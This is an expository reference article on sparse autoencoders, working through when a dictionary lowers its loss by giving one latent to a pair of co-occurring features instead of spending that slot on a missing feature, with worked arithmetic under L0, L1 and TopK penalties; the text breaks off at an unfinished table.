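# When a sparse dictionary gains from giving a latent to a pair of co-occurring features

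## Sparse dictionaries and the choice of what to put in them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few recognisable parts. The parts come from a fixed-length list called the dictionary. Each part in use adds to the training loss, so using one entry for two parts that often occur together can lower the loss. Interpretability researchers mostly regard such merged entries as a defect, since they want each entry to match one thing that the model represents. Whether a merged entry lowers the loss depends on how often the two parts co-occur, how heavily the loss penalises active entries, and what else the entry could have represented.

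### Activations, latents and the loss

As a language model reads text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, the activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Most work on SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$x \approx f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + f_3 a_3 + \dots$$

Each direction $a_i$ stands for one property of the text, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that property is present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives mentioning cats and involving algebraic geometry as examples. From here on, a *feature* is such a direction, present on some tokens and absent on the rest. A layer can carry more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this superposition. Superposition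 works because only a few features are present at once, but it makes single neurons hard to interpret, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated features.

An SAE tries to get the features back with two maps:

$$z = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into $N$ numbers, most of them zero. In the simplest design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The decoder, on the right, adds up directions to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each of the $N$ units is a *latent*. Its row of $W_e$ and a bias determine when it fires, and its column of $W_d$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The row and column can point in different directions, which the argument below relies on.

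Researchers choose the number of latents, $N$, before training. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Other groups have since trained SAEs with 16 million.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. $S$ is either L0, the number of active latents, or L1, the sum of their activations, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per active latent or per unit of activation. L0 is the more natural measure, but a count has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so SAEs that penalise L0, such as JumpReLU SAEs, have to use approximate gradients.

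L1 has a slope, but it needs an extra constraint because halving every activation and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Like many others, Dorrell (2026) prevents this in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* by fixing the length of each decoder column at one.

TopK SAEs don't use $\lambda$. On each token they keep the $K$ largest encoder outputs, set the rest to zero, and train mainly on reconstruction error. (BatchTopK fixes the average number across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more than a simple one.) The loss doesn't penalize a latent for being active, but each active latent takes one of the $K$ places. Merging two features into one latent therefore frees a place for a third when a token contains more features than there are places, but saves nothing when there are places to spare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso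 (2025) report in *Sparse but Wrong* that the SAE mixes correlated features when the number of active latents is too low, as one would expect. They also think that this number is too low in most commonly used SAEs.

### One slot, two features

A language model plausibly has a feature A that is present when the token is "the" and a feature B that is present throughout mathematical prose. An SAE might give each feature its own *single-feature latent*, whose decoder direction is that feature's direction. Or it might contain a *joint latent*, which fires when both features are present, as on "the" in mathematical prose, and writes their sum. Each latent takes up one of the SAE's $N$ *slots*.

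Suppose that, in 10,000 tokens, 500 are "the" (feature A), 200 are in mathematical prose (feature B), and 15 are both. The marginal frequencies, which include the overlap, are $p_A = 0.05$ and $p_B = 0.02$, and the joint frequency is $p_{AB} = 0.0015$. A is present without B on 485 tokens, B without A on 185, and neither on 9,315.

The example comes from real dictionaries, in which Bricken and colleagues found latents that they described as "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. Wider dictionaries had even narrower latents. The meaning of such a latent is open to dispute. The model may have a feature for that specific combination, or it may have two separate features that the SAE has combined into one latent.

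### Till's three features

In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (February 2024), Demian Till argued that the L1 penalty itself encourages an autoencoder to learn latents for common combinations of features. His argument depends on four premises.

1. A layer has three features, A, B and C. A and B are far more common than C, and any of them can appear together.
2. When A and B do appear together, their strengths stand in a roughly fixed proportion, so a single direction can represent the pair.
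3. The SAE has only three latents.
4. The encoder can tell A alone from A with B.

The fourth premise constrains the encoder. A joint latent that fired *in addition to* the latents for A and B would save nothing, so the latent for A has to shut off whenever B is present. Its encoder row therefore needs a negative weight on B, even though its decoder direction is just A.

An ordinary ReLU encoder can use separate latents for A alone, B alone and the pair, at least with two features that are each either 0 or 1. One commenter supplied the weights after another asked for them. With A and B as the coordinate axes, the encoder rows are (1, −1) for A alone, (−1, 1) for B alone and (1, 1) for the pair. With a bias of −1 on the third latent and no bias on the others, exactly one latent fires, at strength 1, in each of the three cases.

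Given the premises, there are two candidate dictionaries.

| Features on the token | Active latents, dictionary {A, B, C} | Active latents, dictionary {A only, B only, A with B} |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0, and C goes unreconstructed |

Till claims that training may end in the right-hand column, and he sees two harms in that. First, nobody studying this SAE would learn that C exists. Second, the joint latent would have a sensible description in words, so nobody could tell from the latent itself that it is a combination.

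Till then answers two objections. The first is that leaving out C adds reconstruction error every time C appears. Till agrees, but says the gain in sparsity outweighs this error if C is rare enough compared with the pair and $\lambda$ is high enough. The second is that lowering $\lambda$ might bring C back. He replies that this risks losing the sparse code that made the latents readable, and he doubts that a good intermediate value has to exist.

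He bases this doubt on the families of near-duplicate latents that Bricken and colleagues kept finding at every penalty they tried. This is the weakest step in the argument, because they took the same families as a sign that the model's features may really be that finely divided. On their reading, the families are not evidence about the choice of $\lambda$.

The other objection is that a wider dictionary would solve the problem. With four latents there is room for A only, B only, the pair and C. Till agrees that this works as long as premise 2 holds. But if the proportions of A and B vary, the fourth latent may go to a second version of the pair (much A, little B), and C may still be missing. In a realistic model many subsets of features co-occur, and plenty of them will be more common than the rarer single features. Even if the dictionary were wide enough for everything, the single features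 would be hard to find among the latents for their combinations.

One reply to the post pushed this to its limit. With unlimited width, an SAE could give every distinct input its own latent and so achieve perfect reconstruction with one latent active, having thrown away all the structure in the data. For $m$ features that are each on or off, that takes $2^m - 1$ latents, over a million for just 20 features. (Till wasn't sure that a one-layer encoder could keep so many latents from firing on each other's inputs.)

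All this is argument rather than measurement. A commenter added a small toy run in which no latent matched any individual feature, but warned that it proved little about larger models. Three weeks later, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in detail for the first time and found joint latents. The verbal argument has since become standard. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats it with one latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle", and Shi and colleagues state it as a known property of the sparsity penalty.

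### What has a proof so far

Peng and colleagues come closest to contradicting Till. They prove that a dictionary too small for all the features will, under certain conditions, approximately recover the most frequent ones, and that a larger dictionary recovers more of the same list. To show why joint entries lose, they imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree without a sidewalk, this person needs a second invented word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary then has two words and the description uses both, whereas the single word "tree" would have been enough to describe the tree.

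The two results are compatible because they concern different trade-offs. "Sidewalktree" replaces the single words, whereas Till's joint latent is added alongside latents for A and B and displaces C. The two results also treat sparsity differently. Peng and colleagues cap the number of active latents at the largest number of features in any input, with no penalty below the cap. A token with both A and B is already allowed two active latents, so under that rule there is no benefit in using one latent for the pair instead of two. They note that their guarantee requires a suitable cap, and they assume that each feature of a pair sometimes appears without the other (with an adjustment for hierarchies, in which one feature always accompanies another).

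Dorrell keeps the L1 penalty and gives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data. One is that an optimal latent never turns on *only* while another is active. This rules out a joint latent that fires alongside an unchanged latent for A, which agrees with Till's insistence on a latent for "A only".

Till's three latents never fire together. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive latents satisfy his condition, whatever the angle between their decoder directions, if all of them are off at least half the time. In the invented example above, they would all be off on 93% of tokens. Till's dictionary can therefore pass this test, but the test is only a necessary condition for a local optimum and does not rank the two columns of the table.

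We also can't tell from a low loss which column a trained SAE has reached. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents solutions with zero reconstruction loss in which no latent corresponds to a true feature.

None of these works gives the frequency at which the trade-off Till describes changes sign. Anders and colleagues left a version of that question to future work, asking how sparse a composed pair must be, compared with its parts, before the SAE switches to the parts. The calculations of the saving from a joint latent, its comparison with the best missing feature, and the resulting break-even frequency are original to this reference, except where it credits a source.

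### The base case

The calculation uses a setting simple enough to solve by hand, which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) introduce in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* as a warm-up to a harder problem. All features are orthogonal and have length one, and each is either off or on with value 1. The penalty $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, since at 1 or above no single-feature latent would reduce the error by more than its penalty.

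Because the features are orthogonal, their squared errors add, by Pythagoras' theorem. A feature that is present but missing from the dictionary adds 1 to the loss on that token. A feature that is present and has its own latent adds no error, only a penalty of $\lambda$. The loss on a token with both A and B is therefore 2 if neither has a latent, $1 + \lambda$ if one does, and $2\lambda$ if both do.

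Michaud and colleagues assume that every latent responds to a single feature, and conclude that the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent features. Their model therefore excludes joint latents, and they mention Till's argument only as something that might distort their estimates of feature frequencies.

The base case differs from real models in some known ways. When features outnumber dimensions, they cannot all be orthogonal, so the errors will not add exactly. The base case also assumes that features are either on or off, which guarantees Till's second premise and removes his worry about many versions of one pair in different proportions. Under L1, an SAE does slightly better by under-reconstructing. By this reference's own arithmetic, the best activation for a lone feature is $1 - \lambda/2$, which gives a loss of $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$. With $\lambda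 = 0.1$, that is 0.0975 instead of the 0.1 for exact reconstruction. This difference is small enough to ignore, but it grows with $\lambda$. Finally, the base case assumes that the encoder fires each latent exactly when it should. The weights from the comment thread achieve this for two features, but a real encoder has to do it for thousands of overlapping features at once.

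## What a joint latent saves on each token

In the base case, the dictionary already has single-feature latents for A and B, and one more slot goes to a joint latent for the pair. Adding the joint latent doesn't change the loss on tokens with A alone or B alone. It lowers the loss only on tokens with both, by an amount that depends on how the loss measures sparsity.

### A penalty on the number of active latents

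On a token with both features, the joint latent reconstructs the activation as accurately as the two single-feature latents do, but its L0 penalty is $\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$. This saves $\lambda$ on each co-occurrence, or $\lambda\, p_{AB}$ per token on average.

In the example of 10,000 tokens, A and B occur 700 times in total, and 15 tokens contain both. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a joint latent reduces the total penalty for the two features from 70 to 68.5. This is a reduction of about 2%, or 0.00015 per token averaged over all 10,000 tokens.

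A joint latent for $n$ features replaces $n$ active latents with one, so it saves $(n-1)\lambda$ on each token where all $n$ are present. This assumes that the dictionary otherwise has only single-feature latents. If it already has a joint latent for A and B, adding one for A, B and C saves only $\lambda$ on each token with all three, because it replaces two active latents, not three.

### A penalty on activation strength

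L1 gives a smaller saving. The joint latent's decoder direction must have length one, so it is $(A+B)/\sqrt{2}$, and the latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to write both features at full strength. The two single-feature latents fire at 1 each, for a total of 2. The saving is $(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda$, or about $0.59\lambda$. (In a toy SAE trained with L1 on orthogonal features of length one, the latent that wrote two features at once fired at 1.42.)

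| Features in the joint latent | Saving under L0 | Saving under L1, exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\lambda$ | $0.59\lambda$ |
| 3 | $2\lambda$ | $1.27\lambda$ |
| 4 | $3\lambda$ | $2\lambda$ |

Under L1, unlike L0, the saving depends on the strengths of the features. For features of strength $a$ and $b$, it is $\lambda\,(a + b - \sqrt{a^2+b^2})$, which is less than $\lambda$ times the weaker strength. With strengths of 1 and 0.5, the saving is $0.38\lambda$.

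These figures assume exact reconstruction, but the best activations under L1 are slightly too low, an effect that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call shrinkage. For any strength $m$ the best activation is $m - \lambda/2$, and each active latent recovers $\lambda^2/4$ of its penalty. The joint latent recovers this once and the separate latents recover it twice, so the saving becomes

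$$(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ this is about 0.056, compared with 0.1 under L0.

A published L1 coefficient may need rescaling before it is used in this formula. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) quotes a result by Wright and Sharkey in which the best activation is $g - cd/2$, where $g$ is the true strength, $c$ the L1 coefficient and $d$ the number of dimensions. Averaging the squared error over the dimensions, instead of summing it, gives the extra factor of $d$. For a loss with an averaged error, the $\lambda$ used here equals $cd$.

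Shrinkage can be large in practice. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tests for it by recording which latents fire, freezing the decoder, and re-optimising only the activations for reconstruction. The activations tended to rise in ReLU models but not in TopK models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the test and reports that the activations of an L1 SAE rose by nearly a quarter on average, closing 91% of its reconstruction gap. The mean activation of a TopK SAE didn't change. If all features had strength 1, a rise of a quarter would correspond to $\lambda = 0.4$. The correction for shrinkage would then reduce a saving of 0.23 by 0.04, so it would no longer be negligible.

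The length of the decoder column also matters for a published proof. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, consider a feature B that never appears without A. They let the latent for B write a share $s$ of A as well, and reduce the activation of A's own latent by the same amount. Reconstruction stays perfect for every $s$ from 0 to 1, and the L1 penalty on each co-occurrence is $(2 - s)\lambda$. Complete merging thus saves a full $\lambda$. But their merged decoder column, $B + sA$, is longer than one. With the column rescaled to length one, the saving is

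$$\lambda\,\bigl(1 + s - \sqrt{1+s^2}\bigr),$$

which still increases with $s$ but reaches only $0.59\lambda$ at $s = 1$. Their conclusion that merging lowers the loss therefore survives the usual constraint, with a smaller saving.

### A fixed number of places

Under TopK, a joint latent can only save by lowering reconstruction error. Suppose a token has $m$ features, including A and B, each with its own latent. Adding a joint latent for A and B lets $k$ active latents cover $k+1$ features instead of $k$. This lowers the error by 1 if $m > k$ and leaves it unchanged if $m \le k$.

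Let $r$ be the average reduction in error over all tokens with both A and B. The saving per token is then $r\, p_{AB}$, and $r$ replaces $\lambda$ in every formula for L0 that involves a pair. In the base case, $r$ is the share of these tokens that have more than $k$ features. If 6 of the 15 co-occurrences in the example had more than $k$ features, $r$ would be 0.4.

When features differ in strength, the place freed by a joint latent goes to the strongest feature left out. Suppose a token has A and B at strength 1 and two more features at 0.6 and 0.3. With two places, the joint latent makes room for the feature at 0.6 and removes an error of 0.36. With three places, it makes room for the feature at 0.3 and removes 0.09. With four places, it removes nothing. Increasing $k$ therefore has much the same effect as lowering $\lambda$. For a joint latent of three or more features, each further freed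 place removes less error than the one before, so $(n-1)r$ overstates the saving.

Unlike $\lambda$, $r$ isn't set directly. It depends on how many other features are active on the tokens with A and B, so it can differ from pair to pair, and on whether the dictionary has latents for the features left out. BatchTopK reduces these differences because a freed place can go to any token in the batch. The place goes to the largest output below the cut-off, so $r$ is close to the square of the cut-off activation for every pair.

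A large $r$ is consistent with the mixing that *Sparse but Wrong* found when too few latents are active. The paper also reports that SAEs mix features when too *many* are active. But $r$ is zero when there are places to spare, so some other mechanism must cause the mixing in that case.

### A lemma covering L1 and TopK

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states a general version of the result. According to its lemma, both L1 and TopK strictly favour merged latents over separate ones when reconstruction is equally good.

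Their proof uses two kinds of sample. Some contain only a general feature, at strength $z_1$, and the rest contain it together with an orthogonal remainder, at strength $z_2$. A parameter $\alpha$ runs from 0, where each has its own latent, to 1, where one latent writes both. On the samples with both, the activations are

$$(1-\alpha)\,z_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}.$$

For L1, the lemma then follows because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. For TopK, the paper points out that the first activation is zero at $\alpha = 1$, which leaves one active latent instead of two and frees a place for another.

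Equal reconstruction requires the second latent to write $\alpha z_1$ of the general feature and $z_2$ of the remainder. A single decoder direction can do this on every sample only if $z_1$ and $z_2$ keep a constant ratio, which is Till's second premise.

The L1 half of the lemma does not need this assumption. Suppose the merged latent writes a fixed amount $s$ of the general feature for each unit of the remainder, and the general feature's own latent supplies the difference, $z_1 - s z_2$. Reconstruction is then exact whenever $z_1 \ge s z_2$, and the saving is $\lambda z_2 (1 + s - \sqrt{1+s^2})$. So under L1, some merging lowers the loss if $z_1/z_2$ has a positive lower bound.

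The TopK half of the claim can't be repaired in the same way. For any $\alpha$ below 1, both latents are still active, so partial merging saves no places. Even complete merging helps only on tokens with more features than the SAE has places for, so "strictly" is too strong for an SAE with places to spare.

A more important limitation here is that Jin and colleagues consider only samples in which the remainder never appears without the general feature. The merged latent can therefore replace the remainder's latent, keeping the total at two. In the example with "the" and mathematical prose, B appears without A on 185 tokens, and replacing B's latent would leave those tokens poorly reconstructed. The dictionary therefore needs a third latent, and the lemma doesn't account for what else that latent could represent.

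(The paper also has a slip that could confuse readers. Its formula for the merged direction gives the general feature at $\alpha = 0$ and the remainder at $\alpha = 1$, which is the reverse of what the text describes. The proof uses only the activations, so it isn't affected.)

### What the encoder has to do

Besides silencing the latents for A and B on co-occurrences, as Till required, the encoder must keep the joint latent silent when only one of the two features is present. The joint latent needs some kind of threshold for this, because its direction overlaps with each of its parts. A commenter on *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* noted that an input with only A still has a component of 1/2 along A + B. Without a threshold, the joint latent would fire on A alone and write some of B where there is none. The weights from the same thread solve this with a bias of −1, so the joint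 latent outputs $a + b - 1$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two features. (For simplicity, the decoder column here is A + B, with length $\sqrt{2}$.)

The bias does no harm when strengths are fixed, but it makes the output too sensitive when they vary. If both features have strength 1.1, the latent outputs 1.2 instead of 1.1. The latent also misfires on A alone whenever $a$ is above 1. The same number determines whether a ReLU latent fires and how strongly, so subtracting a bias changes both.

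Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed their Gated SAE to separate deciding whether a latent fires from estimating how strongly it fires, mainly to fix shrinkage. When the two steps share weights, the Gated SAE is equivalent to an SAE with the JumpReLU function, which outputs zero below a threshold and the unreduced value above it. This function suits joint latents well. An encoder row of (1/2, 1/2) with a threshold of 3/4 gives 1/2 on A alone, which is too low to fire, and exactly $(a+b)/2$ on the pair. For the latent for A alone, a row of (1, −1) with a threshold of 1/2 doesn't fire on the pair unless A is stronger than B by more than 1/2.

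In a real model, other features overlap with B's direction, so a negative weight on B also responds to them. The encoder has to detect the absence of B despite this interference.

### Why tied weights get in the way

Some SAEs have *tied* weights: each latent's encoder row is the same as its decoder column. This makes it hard to silence the latents for A and B when both features are present. A tied latent that writes exactly A also reads exactly A. Its reading is 1 whether A occurs alone or with B, so no bias or threshold can separate the two cases.

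The latent could tilt away from B, along $A - tB$, but then it would write a negative amount of B on tokens with A alone. With a ReLU and a decoder column of length one, the best choice of tilt and bias ($t \approx 0.62$) still leaves an error of 0.38 on each of these tokens. In the running example, A or B is alone on 670 tokens, so the total error would be about 256, compared with a saving of 1.5 in the penalty.

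A threshold helps somewhat, because a tied JumpReLU latent with a small tilt $t$ has an error of only about $t^2$ on A alone. In the example, the joint latent gives a net gain only if $t$ is below about 0.05, and the threshold then has to separate two readings that differ by 5%. Ordinary variation in the strength of A would be enough to prevent that.

Toy experiments mostly agree. An untied SAE with eight latents, trained on four independent features each present 20% of the time, learned a joint latent for two of them as well as a latent for each of those two alone. A tied SAE on the same data learned the four features and left its other four latents unused. The result was less clean on language models, where tied JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed signs of absorption or something similar, possibly because they had fewer latents than the model has features. Tied SAEs in toy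 models also mix co-occurring features when they have too few latents.

Tying the weights also makes reconstruction harder. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses tied weights and lists preventing absorption as one benefit, but acknowledges that tying may worsen reconstruction. Widely used SAEs leave the weights untied, and their encoder and decoder vectors differ after training. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares each latent's encoder and decoder vectors in two public collections. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.8 for the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, though it drops to about 0.55 in early layers. For the Llama Scope SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, it is well below 0.8.

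For comparison, a latent with encoder row (1, −1) and decoder column (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.71. The measured values are therefore easily compatible with the inhibitory weights that joint latents require. They don't show that joint latents are the reason, because an encoder can also use such weights to cancel interference between overlapping features.

### When the strengths vary

In the base case, every feature has strength 1. Suppose instead that the strengths of A and B vary independently around 1 with standard deviation $\sigma$. Single-feature latents can match both strengths, since each latent has its own activation. A joint latent has only one activation, so it can match the sum of the strengths but not their difference.

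If the strengths are $1+\varepsilon_A$ and $1+\varepsilon_B$, the best multiple of A + B leaves a squared error of $(\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)^2/2$. The average of this is $\sigma^2$. A joint latent used on every co-occurrence therefore saves

$$\lambda - \sigma^2$$

under L0. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ the saving is 0.09, and it reaches zero at $\sigma = 0.32$. Under L1 the same error comes off a smaller saving, which reaches zero at $\sigma = 0.24$.

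The error is smaller when the strengths rise and fall together. With correlation $\rho$, it is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is zero when the proportions are fixed, as Till assumed. A plain ReLU encoder does worse. Its output $a + b - 1$, described above, leaves errors of $\varepsilon_B$ and $\varepsilon_A$ in the two features, and their squares add up to $2\sigma^2$ on average. The formula $\lambda - \sigma^2$ therefore assumes an encoder with a separate threshold.

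Using the joint latent only when A and B are about equally strong, and the separate latents otherwise, would save more. For normally distributed strengths, it would save $0.48\lambda$ even when $\lambda - \sigma^2$ is zero. But a single latent can't activate only in those cases, because its encoder compares one weighted sum with one threshold. It can detect that A isn't much stronger than B or that B isn't much stronger than A, but not both.

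A toy experiment with the set-up of Chanin and colleagues trains an L1 SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 is present on 25% of inputs and feature 1 on 5%, always together with feature 0. When all feature strengths are fixed, the SAE learns a joint latent for features 0 and 1, and feature 0's own latent does not fire on inputs that contain both. In a variant, the strength of feature 0 has a standard deviation of 0.1.

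The joint latent still appeared, but feature 0's latent was no longer always silent when it fired:

| Strength of feature 0 | Strength of feature 1 | Activation of feature 0's own latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

The researchers call this partial absorption. The joint latent fired equally strongly on all three inputs, and feature 0's latent made up the difference as though the joint latent were contributing about 0.8 of feature 0. When feature 0 had a strength of 0.75, that contribution was already slightly too large, and feature 0's latent couldn't correct it because activations can't be negative.

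This matches the arithmetic. Only one of the two strengths varies, so a joint latent alone would leave an average error of $\sigma^2/2 = 0.005$. The L1 coefficient was 0.00003. Even if the loss averages the error over the 50 dimensions, $\lambda$ is only $50 \times 0.00003 = 0.0015$. Complete merging would then save less than 0.001 in L1 penalty, so silencing feature 0's latent on every co-occurrence would raise the loss.

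Under L1, however, a weak activation adds only a small penalty. Writing 0.8 of feature 0 through the joint latent saves $0.52\lambda$ whenever the strength is at least 0.8, nearly as much as the $0.59\lambda$ saved by merging completely. The SAE's exact share is harder to explain. For normally distributed strengths, the loss is lowest at a share of about 0.65 or 0.76, depending on whether the loss sums or averages the squared error, and the SAE's share was slightly higher than both.

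This compromise would save nothing under an L0 penalty. A latent that fires at 0.20 incurs the same penalty as one that fires at 1, so the joint latent and the correction together incur $2\lambda$, the same as the separate latents. A correction lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. SAEs that penalise the number of active latents should therefore merge the two features completely or not at all on a given token, while SAEs trained with L1 can merge them partially.

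### When the pair is more than the sum of its parts

So far the activation for A with B has been the sum of the activations for each. A model might also add something when the two occur together. Take an extra component, orthogonal to every feature, with squared length $\delta^2$. The latents for A and B can't write it, so their loss on a co-occurrence is $2\lambda + \delta^2$. A joint latent can include the extra component in its decoder direction and still incur only $\lambda$. Its saving rises to

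$$\lambda + \delta^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta^2 = 0.05$, the saving is 50% larger than in the base case. If the strengths also vary, the saving is roughly $\lambda + \delta^2 - \sigma^2$.

The extra component could have its own latent, which would fire alongside those for A and B. This would remove $\delta^2$ of error but add $\lambda$ of penalty, so it would lower the loss only if $\delta^2$ is greater than $\lambda$. The joint latent always saves $2\lambda$ more than this separate latent would on each co-occurrence. A component too weak to justify its own latent can therefore still increase the saving from a joint one.

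Under TopK the corresponding saving is $r + \delta^2$. The $\delta^2$ term doesn't depend on how crowded the token is, so a joint latent can reduce the error even when there are places to spare. This might contribute to the mixing that *Sparse but Wrong* found at high numbers of active latents, though nobody appears to have tested that.

The extra term is zero for some interactions between A and B. If both features are only weaker when they appear together, the activation stays in the plane that A and B span, so the single-feature latents can match it by firing less strongly.

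A positive $\delta^2$ would also mean that both sides are partly right in the dispute over latents such as "the" in mathematical prose. The joint latent would be partly a discovery, since a dictionary of single features would miss the extra component, and partly a way to reduce the penalty.

The evidence for such components is indirect. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the set of active latents for a phrase is the union of the sets for its parts. They reason that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents without removing those for "shovel". They built 200 sequences in which a noun gains up to five adjectives, and checked which of the noun's original latents stayed active on the noun. They found that the adjectives changed the set of latents substantially more than they changed the concept, and concluded that SAE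 latents don't combine as a simple union outside idealised settings.

That result is compatible with extra components, but joint latents would produce it even if the model's features were perfectly additive. A latent for "yellow shovel" lowers the penalty by turning off the latent for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues also separate lost latents whose encoder reading is near zero from those whose reading is strongly negative, and interpret the latter as suppressed. Inhibitory encoder weights would cause strongly negative readings whether or not the model adds an extra component for the pair.

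In their toy experiment, by contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs responded to two features with roughly the union of the latents for each. The base case implies that a joint latent for any co-occurring pair would have lowered the loss if slots were available. With 70 features there are 2,415 possible pairs, so perhaps no single pair occurred often enough for training to produce a joint latent for it.

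Measuring $\delta^2$ directly would require inputs in which A and B can be present separately and together while everything else is held constant. Subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect would then give the extra component without using an SAE.

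## What the slot would otherwise earn

In the running example, a joint latent for "the" in mathematical prose reduces the penalty by 1.5 over 10,000 tokens. Whether that is a good use of a slot depends on which features the dictionary still lacks. The *opportunity cost* of the joint latent is the reduction in loss from giving its slot to the best of those features instead.

### The value of a missing feature

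Take a third feature C, of length one, that has no latent. In the base case, a latent for C replaces an error of 1 with a penalty of $\lambda$. It therefore gains $1-\lambda$ on each occurrence, which averages

$$p_C\,(1-\lambda)$$

per token. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature that occurs on 20 of the 10,000 tokens gains 18.

If C has strength $m$, leaving it out adds $m^2$ to the loss, and the gain becomes $p_C(m^2-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature at half strength must occur six times as often as one at full strength to be worth as much. A feature weaker than $\sqrt{\lambda}$, here 0.32, isn't worth a slot at any frequency. L1 has a lower cut-off. The gain after shrinkage is $p_C(m-\lambda/2)^2$ for any feature stronger than $\lambda/2$, so all such features have a positive gain.

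Under TopK, C's latent removes an error of 1 on a token where fewer than $k$ other latents are active. On a token where $k$ others are already active, it has to displace one of them, which gains nothing if all strengths are equal. A small $k therefore lowers the gain from representing a missing feature, and it also raises the saving from a joint latent. Under BatchTopK, C's latent displaces an output near the cut-off $t$ somewhere in the batch. The gain is about $p_C(m^2-t^2)$, which is the L0 formula with $t^2$ in place of $\lambda$.

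### Why frequent features come first

Michaud and colleagues extend this reasoning to the whole dictionary. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the lowest average loss those latents can achieve when the feature is present. The best dictionary solves

$$\min \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

For a feature that is either on or off, $L_i$ is 1 with no latent and $\lambda$ with one or more. The first latent therefore lowers the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and a second doesn't lower it further. The optimal choice is to give one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features, because moving any of these latents to a rarer feature would raise the loss by $1-\lambda$ times the difference in frequency.

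Suppose frequency falls with rank as a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The next slot is then worth about $p_N(1-\lambda)$, which shrinks as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Summing over the features still missing gives the loss above $\lambda\sum_i p_i$, the penalty that would remain if every feature had a latent. This excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling the width divides the value of the next slot by 2.8, and a tenfold increase divides it by 32. The saving from a joint latent for a given pair doesn't depend on $N$, so in a wider dictionary a joint latent needs a smaller saving to justify its slot.

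The average error is a poor guide to which features are missing. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that this error can be low even when an SAE reconstructs rare features badly, and proposes a measure that weights every feature equally.

Michaud and colleagues make three assumptions to split the loss into one term per feature: each latent fires only when its own feature is present, its decoder direction lies within that feature's subspace, and the subspaces are orthogonal. The second assumption excludes a joint latent for A and B, because A + B lies in neither feature's subspace. The first, read literally, allows one, since a joint latent fires only when A is present. A joint latent would also make the split fail, because the latent for A alone has to switch off when B is present. The loss on A then depends on B, which no function $L_A(n_A)$ can express.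 Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping features violate their assumptions, which they make for convenience.

### Features that take many slots

Besides capturing a missing feature, a slot could help cover a feature that has several dimensions. Some features may be like this, as when a model arranges the days of the week in a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As they added latents, each latent fired on a shorter arc and the total loss kept falling slightly, levelling off only after dozens of latents. They call this *tiling* the manifold. Till worries that a dictionary could similarly use several latents for one pair, each for a different proportion of A to B.

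To see how much of a dictionary tiling could take up, they let the loss on every feature fall as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. One more latent on feature $i$ is then worth $\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. At the optimum this value is the same for every feature that has latents, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

| | $\alpha < \beta$ | $\beta < \alpha$ |
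|---|---|---|
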